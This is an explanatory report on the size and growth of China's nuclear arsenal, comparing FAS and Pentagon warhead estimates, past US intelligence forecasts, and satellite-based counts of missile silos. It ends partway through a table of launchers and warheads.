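# China's nuclear arsenal: how large it is, how it compares, and what its size means for catastrophic risk

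## What a warhead count includes, and why China's is uncertain

China is one of nine states with nuclear weapons. It tested its first in 1964, and its arsenal is now the third largest in the world, after those of Russia and the United States, and probably the fastest growing. The Chinese government has never published the arsenal's size. The usual figure is an outside estimate of about 620 warheads, which Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) gave in July 2026 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. A warhead is the explosive part of a nuclear weapon. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues work at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), an American research organisation, and publish their estimates in the Nuclear Notebook, a long-running column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

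China keeps the size of its arsenal secret, so 620 is an outside estimate. The FAS team bases it on official statements, footage of military parades, reports by journalists and think tanks, and commercial satellite images. They check each item against the others and, where they can, in private conversations with officials. They give a single figure and describe their confidence in words. They trust it more than their figures for Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea, and less than those for the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia.

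Up to 160 of the 620 warheads are less certain than the rest, because the team assigns them to new missile silos whose contents it cannot see. Without them, the force that outsiders can observe would account for about 460. The team seems to include the silo warheads partly because the US defence department (the Pentagon) puts China's stockpile in the low 600s, so the two figures are not independent measurements.

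The estimate of 620 warheads also appears in many publications that look like separate sources. The yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the same number, but two of the people who made the original estimate wrote its chapter *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Our World in Data's chart *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) uses the FAS series. Agreement among these publications is therefore not evidence that 620 is right. Kristensen and colleagues warn that analysts and governments build on each other's reports, sometimes without the reader knowing.

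### Inventory, stockpile and deployed warheads

Counts of the same arsenal can differ severalfold, depending on which warheads they include. The United States, for example, has warheads in every category. Kristensen and Korda estimate that at the start of 2026 it had a *total inventory* of 5,042 intact warheads. Of these, 1,342 were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The other 3,700 made up the *stockpile*, the warheads available to the armed forces. Of the stockpile, 1,770 were *deployed*, meaning they were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, such as bomber bases. The other 1,930 were in central storage, and crews would have to prepare them before use, for instance by installing components and loading them onto launchers.

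A warhead count also leaves out parts kept from dismantled weapons. The United States has roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from such weapons, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), and none of them is included in the 5,042.

| Estimate for January 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total inventory | 5,042 | 620 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | none or negligible |
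| Stockpile | 3,700 | 620 |
| Deployed | 1,770 | about 34 |
| In storage | 1,930 | 586 |

The United States has about eight times as many warheads as China in total inventory, six times as many in its stockpile, and about fifty times as many deployed, so any comparison needs a stated category. The stockpile is usually the right one for asking what a country could use in a war that it had some time to prepare for, because it includes stored warheads, which can be brought out of storage, but not retired ones, which are no longer in service.

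China's 34 deployed warheads are the least certain entry in the table, and the true number could be zero. Kristensen and Korda base the estimate partly on US intelligence reports that some Chinese land-based missiles reach a higher state of readiness during exercises, and partly on private remarks by US officials that Chinese submarines on patrol might carry armed missiles. No one has publicly confirmed either. The FAS team also thinks President Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers makes him unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times.

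The word "operational" can therefore mislead. In its 2024 report to Congress on Chinese military power, the Pentagon wrote that China's stockpile had "surpassed 600 operational warheads". Readers familiar with American and Russian forces will picture 600 warheads on missiles and at bomber bases. The FAS paper *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) objects to the word because China appears to store nearly all its warheads separately from their missiles. In the American sense, China has a few dozen operational warheads at most.

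The Pentagon may not always have meant the same thing by "operational." Its 2020 report put China's operational warheads in the "low-200s" as of late 2019, when the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) put the figure at 290. FAS suggested in *The Pentagon's 2020 China Report* that the Pentagon might be leaving out warheads for weapons that had not yet entered service. If so, part of the gap was a difference in definition. SIPRI's chapter adds to the confusion by using "operational (stockpiled)" for everything in the stockpile. "Stockpile" is the clearer term, and the Pentagon used it in its December 2025 report, which said China's stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 (Korda 2026, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*).

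### What carries the warheads

China can deliver nuclear weapons by land-based missile, submarine and aircraft. It displayed all three together for the first time at a parade in September 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Most of the warheads are for land-based missiles. Some of these are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have ranges above 5,500 km, and many of those can reach the continental United States. Others are regional missiles, such as the DF-26, which has a range of about 4,000 km and can reach Guam and all of India. Six submarines carry twelve missiles each, and the air force has a small number of bombers with a nuclear role.

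China has been building both silos and mobile launchers for its land-based missiles. A silo is a hardened underground tube that holds one missile. It cannot move, so satellites can find it and an enemy can aim at it, but a closed lid hides whether there is a missile inside. A mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries and fires a missile. It can leave its base and hide in a tunnel, which makes it harder to hit and to count. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 of the 320 silos in China's three new desert fields hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in images from several satellite companies, though they accept that it could have happened unseen.

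Even when a missile is confirmed, its number of warheads can be uncertain, because some missiles carry several warheads that can each go to a separate target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs). China's DF-5B can carry up to five warheads and its DF-41 probably up to three. The FAS team counts the more numerous DF-31A as carrying one, but US officials and agencies have contradicted one another on whether it can carry more.

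Other missiles may carry no nuclear warhead. The DF-26 is *dual-capable*, meaning it can take either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and some analysts believe that crews can swap one for the other after the missile is loaded on its truck. China has around 300 DF-26 launchers, and Kristensen and Korda assume that a third of them have a nuclear role. In total, they count 867 Chinese launchers and 620 warheads, with several warheads on some missiles and none on others. The ambiguity also matters in a crisis, when an opponent could see China preparing a conventional DF-26 strike and mistake it for a nuclear one.

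Warheads also differ in *yield*, the energy of the explosion, measured in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons of TNT). The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. China does not publish its warheads' yields. Kristensen and Korda think most warheads on its newer long-range missiles yield several hundred kilotons, a smaller number yield several megatons, and some regional weapons may have much lower yields. The Pentagon said in 2025 that China was probably pursuing weapons below 10 kilotons.

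The area a warhead's blast can destroy grows more slowly than its yield. The radius within which blast reaches a given strength grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so the area grows with the yield to the power 2/3. Analysts therefore compare arsenals in *equivalent megatons*, which they calculate by raising each warhead's yield in megatons to the power 2/3 and adding up the results. One warhead of 1 megaton counts as 1. Eight warheads of 125 kilotons release the same total energy but count as 8 × 0.125^(2/3) = 2, because together they can destroy about twice the area. A country that replaces a few very large warheads with many medium-sized ones can therefore gain destructive capacity while its total megatonnage stays flat. Calculating equivalent megatons for China requires guessing the yields of its warheads.

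### A small force that grew

For most of its history, China's nuclear force was small by choice. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) traces the decision to build the bomb to 1955, after the Korean War and the first Taiwan Strait crisis, when China felt under nuclear threat. Premier Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large", and Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador a year later that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. China first tested a bomb in 1964. In the 1980s, on Zhang's account, the leadership judged the force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and China stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. By 2019 it had about 290 warheads, mostly on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. China built new missile silos from 2020 on, and its arsenal is now estimated at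 620 warheads. Zhang dates the decision on the new force's scale to Xi's military reforms of 2015–16, several years before outsiders saw construction. The FAS figures have a little more than doubled since 2019, while the Pentagon's have roughly tripled, though a change in what the Pentagon counts may explain some of that difference.

### No first use and the undefined minimum

Chinese officials say that China's nuclear policy has not changed. In its November white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office repeated the pledge of *no first use*, under which China will not be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". China also pledges not to use them, or threaten to, against states that have none. The office added that China keeps its nuclear capabilities at the "minimum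 level required for national security" and will never join a nuclear arms race. In *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), the Arms Control Association called the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years, but said it gave only a limited account of the reasons for the build-up.

China has never put a number on the minimum. The Jamestown Foundation, in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, compared the white papers of 1995, 2005 and 2025 and found the same commitment to a minimum force in each. The arsenal more than doubled after 2019 under that unchanged commitment, so its size can't be inferred from the wording. On Zhang's reading, the commitment can stay the same while the arsenal grows. If the minimum is a force that can reliably strike back after an attack, its size depends on how many warheads the opponent could destroy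 on the ground or shoot down in flight. Zhang thinks Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011 and concluded that the old force no longer met that standard against American missiles and missile defences. On this view the minimum can keep rising for as long as American capabilities do, so the commitment is of little use in predicting how large the arsenal will become.

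Beijing also does not accept that it has to publish a figure. The State Council Information Office argued that openness about "intentions and policies" is what matters most in practice, and China's disarmament ambassador told a conference in Geneva that nuclear disarmament is "not a mere game of numbers" (Shen 2026, *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*). The closest China has come to giving an official size is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' statement in April 2026 that its nuclear force is "nowhere near" that of the United States or Russia. That statement is consistent with every outside estimate and would still be true if China had 1,000 warheads.

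Whether China would keep its no-first-use pledge in a war is a separate dispute. Storing warheads away from missiles fits the pledge, because it makes a sudden first strike difficult. But Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said in private that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. The Pentagon judged in 2024 that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule. The new silos and early-warning satellites could let China fire before incoming missiles land, but they could equally protect a force meant only for retaliation. The FAS team sees little evidence that the government has abandoned the policy. That seems a fair reading, though it is hard to test in peacetime how China would act in a desperate war. The pledge does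 not limit how many weapons China builds.

### From a count to a scale of destruction

A stockpile figure is only one input to an estimate of what a nuclear war would do. The number of warheads that explode could be far below 620, since an attack might destroy some before launch, others might fail, and a government might hold some back. The harm from each explosion depends on the warhead's yield, which affects how large an area it can destroy, and on how many people and how much flammable material are in that area. The same warhead would do very different harm over a remote silo field and over the centre of a large city. A war between China and the United States could also involve many more warheads than China owns, because both countries could use theirs.

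The evidence on the size of the arsenal comes from US government statements, satellite images of launchers, and estimates of how much plutonium and uranium China has made. The evidence on consequences comes mostly from models of how many weapons would survive a first strike, how many people would die from blast, fire and fallout, and how smoke would affect the climate and harvests. It also includes expert forecasts of how likely a nuclear catastrophe is.

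## What US intelligence has said, and how its forecasts turned out

Much of what outsiders believe about the size of China's arsenal comes from the US government, mainly from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, and the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on Chinese military power. Both can draw on intercepted communications and informants, which research groups do not have. They rarely publish their evidence because it could reveal how they got it. Kristensen and colleagues warn that such government statements can be institutionally biased and describe the worst case instead of the most likely one.

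Outsiders can't inspect the evidence, but they can check how earlier forecasts turned out. This test is rough because nobody outside China knows the true number for past years either. Outsiders can only compare old estimates with newer ones, and since 2020 many of the newer ones have come from the Pentagon itself.

### The forecasts of 1984 and 1999

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Nuclear Weapons Systems in China* (1984), a brief later declassified, put China's stockpile at 150 to 160 warheads and said that China "will not try to match the superpowers". The analysts thought the stockpile was limited by how many weapons China's leaders believed they needed, not by a shortage of bomb material. Yet a table in the same brief gave 360 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads*, and the analysts forecast 596 by 1989 and as many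 as 818 by 1994.

The brief gives a rare look at what lay behind an official count. For years the government released only redacted copies, but officials had blacked out different passages in different copies, so researchers were later able to reconstruct the full text. The Nuclear Information Project, the FAS group that now writes the Nuclear Notebook, found that the DIA had included 50 nuclear landmines, about a third of the lower total. DIA analysts also thought a few Chinese aircraft probably had nuclear bombs, although they could not find any storage sites for them at airfields. In November of the same year, the DIA published a handbook with a total about 60 warheads higher.

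US intelligence forecasts of China's arsenal for 1989 and 1994 were far too high. The Nuclear Information Project estimates that the 1989 forecast was about 50 percent above the actual force and the 1994 forecast about 100 percent above it. Those percentages imply that China had roughly 400 warheads in both years, which is itself an outside estimate and probably too high. FAS counted only 290 Chinese warheads in 2019. If that is right, and China had not cut its force since 1994, the 1994 forecast was closer to three times the actual force.

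The DIA was forecasting rapid growth around the time that, according to Zhang, China's leaders decided they had enough nuclear weapons. The DIA's general judgement that China would not try to match the superpowers proved much more accurate than its numerical forecasts.

In the 1990s the Central Intelligence Agency published three estimates, all well below the DIA's 1984 projection. In 1999 the DIA forecast that China might have more than 460 warheads by 2020. That figure was more than twice the Pentagon's count for late 2019 and about 60 percent above FAS's. By the Pentagon's count, China passed 460 two or three years later than forecast, but only after a build-up that began around 2020.

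### The Pentagon reports since 2020

The Pentagon first published an estimate of China's warheads in 2020. It put the stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double within a decade. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed this as good news, since doubling would leave China with fewer than 500 warheads rather than the 600 or more implied by the Federation's own count. The US military also expected China's ICBMs to increase from about 100 to about 150.

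Both expectations soon proved wrong. In 2021 outside analysts found the three new silo fields in satellite images. The Pentagon's report that year raised the forecast to as many as 700 warheads by 2027 and at least 1,000 by 2030. An official quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *China Military Power Report Details Advances, Goals in 2020* acknowledged that this exceeded the previous year's projection. A year later the Pentagon counted more than 400 warheads and 300 ICBMs. Bugos and Klare (2023) pointed out in *Pentagon: Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Exceeds 400 Warheads* that the Pentagon had not expected that many warheads until about 2030.

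| Report | Estimate at the time | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA, 1984 | 150–160 in the text, 360 in a table | 818 by 1994 | About twice the actual force, or more |
| DIA, 1999 | – | Over 460 by 2020 | Too high: low 200s (Pentagon) or 290 (FAS) in late 2019 |
| Pentagon, 2020 | Low 200s | At least double in a decade | Too low: the Pentagon counted over 400 by its 2022 report |
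| Pentagon, 2021 | – | Up to 700 by 2027, at least 1,000 by 2030 | Open |
| Pentagon, 2022 | Over 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 | Open; absent from later reports |
| Pentagon, 2023 | Over 500 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | Open |
| Pentagon, 2024 | Over 600 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | Open |
| Pentagon, 2025 | Low 600s through 2024 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | Open |

How far off the 2020 forecast was depends on whose count is used. By the Pentagon's figures, the stockpile doubled by about 2021, eight or nine years early. By FAS's figures, it doubled from 290 to about 580 around the start of 2025, five years early. Part of this difference may come from a change in what the Pentagon counts. FAS calculated that its own total for late 2019 would have been about 215, almost exactly the Pentagon's number, if it had left out bomber weapons and warheads for missiles and submarines not yet in service.

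Even so, the Pentagon missed a major change in China's plans. If Zhang is right to date the decision to 2015–16, the plan was at least four years old when the Pentagon forecast only a doubling. The 1984 forecast was wrong in the opposite direction, but in both cases US analysts seem to have assumed that China would stay on its existing course when its leaders had changed course or were about to. The record suggests that official forecasts are poor at anticipating political decisions, which have mattered most for the size of China's arsenal. It gives little reason to assume that the forecasts always err in the same direction.

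### Where 1,000 and 1,500 come from

Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon's projections are a simple extrapolation. The Pentagon appears to have assumed that China will keep adding warheads at the same annual rate as it did between 2019 and 2023.

The sum is easy to reproduce from the counts of 200 warheads for 2019 and 500 for 2023. China added 300 in four years, or 75 a year. At that pace, it would have 1,025 in 2030 and 1,400 in 2035. Those inputs are rounded, and small changes close the remaining gap. The first count was for late 2019, so if the second was for mid-2023, China added the 300 warheads in only three and a half years. That is about 86 a year, which gives about 1,100 in 2030 and just over 1,500 in 2035.

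However, the Pentagon first published the figure of 1,000 in November 2021, so it can't have derived that figure from growth in 2022 and 2023. It may have used other evidence at first, such as the number of new silos. The later counts did fall close to a straight line between the 2019 count and the 2021 forecast. The Pentagon said openly that it was extrapolating when it gave the figure of 1,500. Its 2022 report made that figure conditional on China continuing "the pace of its nuclear expansion".

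The result depends on the kind of growth one assumes. At 100 warheads a year from 2023, China would have 1,200 in 2030 and 1,700 in 2035. If its arsenal instead kept growing at the same percentage rate, about 26 percent a year, it would have roughly 2,500 in 2030 and 7,800 in 2035. Warhead counts alone are not enough to tell which projection is right. That depends on how many silos China fills, how many warheads it puts on each missile, how many submarines and bombers it builds, and how much bomb material it makes. Kristensen and colleagues call the Pentagon's trajectory feasible, but only if these factors allow it.

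The Pentagon has left the 2035 figure out of every report since 2022. Asked about the omission in December 2024, a defence official said that the Pentagon still expected growth to 2035 "in line with the previous estimates" (Kuramitsu 2025, *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing*). He added that 2035 was more than a decade away and that China might still be deciding what it wanted by then.

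Other officials have repeated that forecast or gone higher. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in March 2025 that China would probably at least triple its stockpile by 2035. If he meant triple the 600 warheads of the time, that is at least 1,800. Billingslea, who was the US envoy for arms control in 2020, told the Senate in *Arms Race 2.0* that China would have at least 1,500 by 2035 and might eventually far exceed that. He said his own warning in 2020 now seemed "overly optimistic".

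### The slowdown reported in December 2025

The latest official count, as of early December 2026, is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). The Pentagon reported that China's warhead production had slowed and that the stockpile was still in the low 600s at the end of 2024. China had previously been adding about 100 warheads a year since 2020, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The Pentagon nevertheless described a "massive nuclear expansion" and continued to expect more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It released the last two editions of the report in the second half of December, so a new one could appear within weeks.

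The evidence for a slowdown is weaker than it looks. The Pentagon's 2024 report had already put the stockpile above 600 as of the middle of that year, so the 2025 report extends the count by only about six months. Growth of 100 warheads a year would add about 50 in that time, and much of that increase could go unnoticed in figures as loose as "over 600" and "low 600s." A six-month pause may also have no bearing on long-term growth. No public official count covers 2025 or 2026, and FAS's estimate of 620 for 2026 does little to fill the gap because it relies on the Pentagon's figure for 2024.

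China's buildup could slow somewhat and still reach the 1,000 warheads forecast for 2030. A straight line from the low 200s in late 2019 to 1,000 at the end of 2030 passes through about 570 at the end of 2024, so China was slightly ahead of that line by the Pentagon's count. Starting from 620 at the end of 2024, it would need to add about 63 warheads a year. If the stockpile was still 620 in the middle of 2026, it would need to add about 84 a year. If China added only 20 between early 2025 and 2026, as a literal reading of FAS's estimates would suggest, continuing at that rate would leave it with about 710 at the end of 2030.

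The Pentagon did not explain why production had slowed. Its report described delays to two reactors that could make plutonium for weapons, and investigations that had removed senior officers and defence-industry managers, but did not connect either to the number of warheads.

Politics may also have influenced the count. The report came out while the Trump administration was seeking better relations with Beijing, and the Inquirer noted that it departed from recent editions' language about the challenge of China's military build-up. In it, the Pentagon called relations with China stronger than they had been in many years, as Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US ‘increasingly vulnerable’* reported, but also described the American homeland as increasingly vulnerable. An administration seeking better relations might prefer a lower number, while a military command asking Congress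 for new weapons might prefer a higher one. There is no direct evidence that either preference changed the count, and the forecast of 1,000 did not change.

### Does the Pentagon underestimate?

Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official now at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, believes the Pentagon's figures have long been too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes General Cotton, who told Congress in March 2025 that China "has outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". China did outpace the 2020 forecast, and at the end of 2024 it was slightly ahead of the 2021 one, but it did not outpace the forecasts made in 1984 and 1999.

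The December 2025 report's claims of a massive expansion and slower warhead production can both be true, though Schneider finds them contradictory. A stockpile that grows by 60 warheads a year instead of 100 is still expanding. China can also deploy more missiles without making more warheads if it made the warheads earlier. Kristensen and colleagues think it did, so their total includes a significant number of warheads for missiles that China is still fielding.

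This also weakens his main calculation. In early 2025 FAS credited China with about 30 armed silos, and in December the Pentagon said China had probably loaded more than 100. Schneider treats the difference as at least 70 new warheads and asks where the slowdown is. But the two figures come from different organisations using different evidence, so the difference does not measure growth during 2025. A loaded silo also doesn't necessarily mean a new warhead, especially since China appears to store nearly all its warheads away from its missiles. Satellite images have not confirmed the loading, though Korda acknowledges that the Pentagon may have learned of it from informants or intercepted signals.

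Schneider also objects to what the Pentagon left out, such as the new DF-61 missile, which China showed at its September 2025 parade. Korda says the parade took place too late for this edition, and that the Pentagon changed the report's format to concentrate on new information and stopped repeating older assessments. Missing weapons therefore do not mean that the Pentagon has lowered its assessment. Schneider has a better case when he calls the missing forecast for 2035 inexplicable, because the Pentagon had already dropped that forecast in 2023, before the format change. They also disagree about the report's launcher numbers, with Schneider seeing no change in ICBMs from the year before and Korda seeing an increase of 50 launchers.

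In his article, Schneider writes that the DIA credited China with 700 ICBMs and at least 132 submarine-launched missiles "by 2025". He probably meant 2035, because he uses the figures to argue about that year and they are hard to reconcile with the 400 ICBMs he takes from the Pentagon report. He concludes that 1,500 warheads in 2035 is a very low estimate. But 1,500 warheads would give those 832 missiles almost two each, so the estimate is very low only if many of the missiles carry several warheads or China builds large numbers of other nuclear weapons.

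Schneider also cites the analyst Richard Fisher's projection of 6,328 to 8,260 warheads by 2035. To get there from 620 in 2026, China would have to add 630 to 850 a year, six to eight times the fastest pace the Pentagon has reported. Schneider argues that a shortage of bomb material can't explain a slowdown, and cites estimates that China has enough for far more warheads than it is thought to own. Having the material would make a larger arsenal possible, but it is not evidence that China has built one. He also points to satellite evidence that China is upgrading its warhead factories. Korda accepts that evidence but thinks the work could be for improving existing warheads, building more, or both.

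Schneider attributes the low count to Chinese disinformation passed through double agents, "deep state" analysis inside the US government, or both. He shows that China would have a motive to deceive and might have the opportunity, but gives no evidence that it did so here. The same explanation could be used to dismiss any count that seemed too low. His doubts are long-standing. In the National Institute for Public Policy's *Current and Projected Growth of China’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2024), he recalls turning down responsibility for the China report while at the Pentagon because he thought it "a lost cause". He was also appalled by a 2010 intelligence estimate on Chinese nuclear forces, but his stated complaint was that the people who wrote it did not understand American nuclear policy, which is little evidence that their warhead count was wrong.

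On balance, there is little reason to think the Pentagon's current count is too low. The forces FAS can observe account for only about 460 warheads, which supports a lower figure more than a higher one but doesn't prove either. There is more reason to think the forecasts could again prove too low, because that happened only a few years ago.

### China's replies

Chinese officials reject the Pentagon's reports. After the 2022 edition, the foreign ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian said that China had "exercised utmost restraint" and repeated China's commitment to a minimum force. After the 2024 edition, the defence ministry spokesperson Zhang Xiaogang urged the United States to "stop fabricating false narratives". Others have called the American claims sensationalised or exaggerated. None of these replies included a number of warheads.

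It is therefore unclear what Chinese officials dispute. An official who calls a Pentagon report exaggerated might mean that China has fewer than 600 warheads, or that the number is about right but the Pentagon is wrong about China's intentions. These replies don't help establish whether China has 500 warheads or 700. China also has reason to withhold a figure even if the American one is wrong, because uncertainty makes it harder for an opponent to plan an attack on its forces.

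The claims that Chinese officials have not disputed are more informative. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Chinese government has not denied adding mobile ICBMs or building the three silo fields, though it has barely acknowledged either. Denying the silo fields would be difficult, because commercial satellites have photographed them since construction began.

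## Counting launchers from satellite images

Outsiders can see many of China's launchers, but not the warheads inside storage tunnels. Analysts count the missile bases, garages, silos and submarines in commercial satellite images and work out how many warheads they would need. Most of the Nuclear Notebook's estimate of 620 warheads comes from this kind of calculation. The launcher count is fairly solid, but turning it into a warhead count takes several assumptions that can't be checked from images.

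### From garages to warheads

Analysts begin by finding the bases. China's armed forces build to standard layouts and dimensions, so someone who knows one missile garrison can recognise others. The Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, is also organised regularly, into six regional commands of six to eight missile brigades each. Kristensen and colleagues count about 45 brigades with ballistic or cruise missiles, of which about 34 have launchers that could fire nuclear missiles or are converting to them.

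The analysts then work out which missile each brigade has. Parades help, because China sometimes displays missiles with their names on them. In September 2025, one canister was marked "DF-31BJ". The J probably stands for *jing* ("well"), the Chinese military's word for a silo, so the DF-31B is probably the missile meant for the new silo fields. Other identifications are less certain. According to table notes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), analysts normally associate the 613 Brigade with a missile that flies 800 km, but in August 2021 the brigade fired missiles about 1,400 km. A launcher in a March 2026 image of a base at Chifeng could be either a DF-41 or a new DF-61, because the two look identical.

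To count launchers, analysts often count garage bays. At Zhangye, two new garages with twelve bays each imply 24 DF-26 launchers, and the garages at the DF-41 bases imply about 28. A bay count gives the number of launchers a base can hold, which may be more than it has. Submarines are easier to count. Satellite images showed that the two newest have twelve launch tubes each, although some analysts had thought they might carry 16 missiles each. Images from 8 March 2026 showed the entire fleet in port, with four submarines at their base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard.

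Deciding which launchers have a nuclear role takes more judgement. The FAS team counts about a third of the DF-26 launchers as nuclear, because the role requires special equipment and trained crews, and China has probably made nuclear warheads for only some of the launchers. The team leaves out the DF-17, a medium-range missile that carries a hypersonic glider. The Pentagon wrote in 2022 that the DF-17 might carry a nuclear warhead, but has since described it only as conventional. The team also used to count a few nuclear bombs for aircraft but no longer does, partly because the H-6N, the only bomber it considers nuclear-capable, has no bomb bay.

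Finally, the team multiplies the number of nuclear launchers by an assumed number of warheads per missile, then adds warheads that China has probably made for missiles not yet in service.

### How researchers found the silo fields

The biggest change to the launcher count came in 2021, when researchers found three fields of missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts. The clue came from Jilantai, a training area in Inner Mongolia. In 2019 the Federation of American Scientists described a new type of silo there and predicted that, if the design worked, China would build similar ones for operational missiles. By February 2021 at least 16 silos were under construction at Jilantai, according to the federation's *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*. Large inflatable domes covered many of the building sites.

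Jeffrey Lewis, then a professor at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had heard rumours that China was building silos faster than anyone had reported. He suggested that Decker Eveleth, a student and his former intern, look into it. Lewis tells the story in Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Silos in the Chinese Desert* (2021). Eveleth looked across China for domes like those at Jilantai, at one point dividing Inner Mongolia into a grid and searching it block by block.

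He used images from Planet, a company whose satellites photograph almost everywhere daily at a resolution of three metres. Sharper images were available, but each covered only about 30 square miles, so they were of little use to someone who didn't yet know where to look. At Planet's resolution, a silo hole six metres wide is only two pixels across, while a dome of 4,125 square metres fills more than 450 pixels. The domes kept out cold and sandstorms and hid the details of the silos, but they also made the sites much easier to find.

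Eveleth found 120 sites near Yumen, in Gansu province, and Planet then took sharper pictures. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth 2021) gave several reasons for thinking that these were silos. Some images showed a round excavation at a site before a dome went up there. The domes stood about 3 km apart in a regular pattern. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, ran from each of several bunkers to ten different domes, as they might from a launch control centre to its silos. Lewis and Eveleth also corrected their earlier statement that construction began after February 2021, because older images showed work from March 2020 that they had overlooked.

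Korda and Kristensen found the second field in July, near Hami in Xinjiang, about 240 miles from the first. They called the construction "the most significant expansion of the Chinese nuclear arsenal ever", according to The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten*. In August Rod Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, disclosed the third field. In *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, Lee relied on images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites and on the field's resemblance to the other sites, because no known Rocket Force unit was nearby. FAS calls this field Yulin; others call it Ordos or Hanggin Banner.

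The early counts were incomplete. *China's nuclear missile silo expansion* (Kristensen and Korda, 2021) reported only about 40 silos at the third field, and *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) gave a total of at least 250. The FAS team now counts 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, a total of 320.

Some people first suggested that the structures were wind turbines, and Yumen does have a large wind farm. By late 2021 that explanation was hard to defend. Builders had removed more than 40 of the shelters, and *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes apparent silo hatches underneath, along with small auxiliary buildings and access roads with turns wide enough for missile transporters. FAS also checked another site with similar spacing and found that it was a wind farm. US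 military officials appeared to confirm that the three fields were part of China's nuclear programme.

### What the images leave open

China may have built more silos than it has missiles to put in them. Lewis leaned strongly towards this view in 2021, while Eveleth was neutral. In the late 1970s, the United States considered a similar scheme, which would have moved 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters. The Soviet Union would have had to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying the missiles. China studied the American plan in the 1980s and chose a cheaper option, building fake silos to protect its DF-5 missiles.

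Kristensen and Korda asked why China would need more than one field for such a shell game. The question is fair, but extra fields would also give an attacker more targets, so having several fields doesn't rule out empty silos.

The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 silos. As many as 220 could still be empty, so a partial shell game remains possible. The Pentagon's 2025 report lists 550 ICBM launchers but only 400 missiles, so at least 150 launchers, in silos or on trucks, had no missile. Kristensen and colleagues also see construction continuing at all three fields, which suggests that some silos are empty simply because China hasn't finished them.

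The FAS team's failure to see widespread loading is weak evidence against the Pentagon's claim, because satellites don't watch every silo all the time. But in April and May 2024 the team did see covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, too low for crews to load missiles beneath them. The covers probably hid repairs to faulty silo lids, a problem that US intelligence had reported earlier that year. Since the team could see those covers in commercial images, it would be somewhat surprising if it had missed the loading of more than 100 missiles.

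A missile loaded in a silo might also have no warhead on it. Tunnels at Yumen and Hami could serve as warhead stores, but nobody has confirmed this, and the team has found no tunnels at Yulin. The purpose of other new construction is also hard to determine. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) reported more than 80 pads near the silo fields. Mobile missile launchers or air-defence batteries might use them. The pads could help China's missiles survive an attack, but counting them does not show how many launchers or warheads China has.

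The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *New Silo Type Built at 1st Test and Training District in Jilantai* describes a structure that may hold several missiles at once. The structure seems too shallow for ICBMs, but it's unclear from the images what it will fire.

### The 2026 estimate as a sum

The force table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) makes it possible to follow the calculation line by line.

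| Weapon | Launchers | Warheads assumed | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26 regional missile | 300 | 1 each on a third | 100 |
| DF-5A ICBM | 6 | 1 each | 6 |
| DF-5B ICBM | 12 | 5 each | 60 |
| DF-5C ICBM | 5 | 1 each | 5 |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG mobile ICBMs | 104 | 1 each | 104 |
| DF-31B ICBM in the new silos | 320 | 150 in all | 150 |
| DF-41 mobile ICBM | 28 | 3 each | 84 |
| *All ICBMs* | *475* | | *409* |
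| JL-3 missile on six submarines | 72 | 1 each | 72 |
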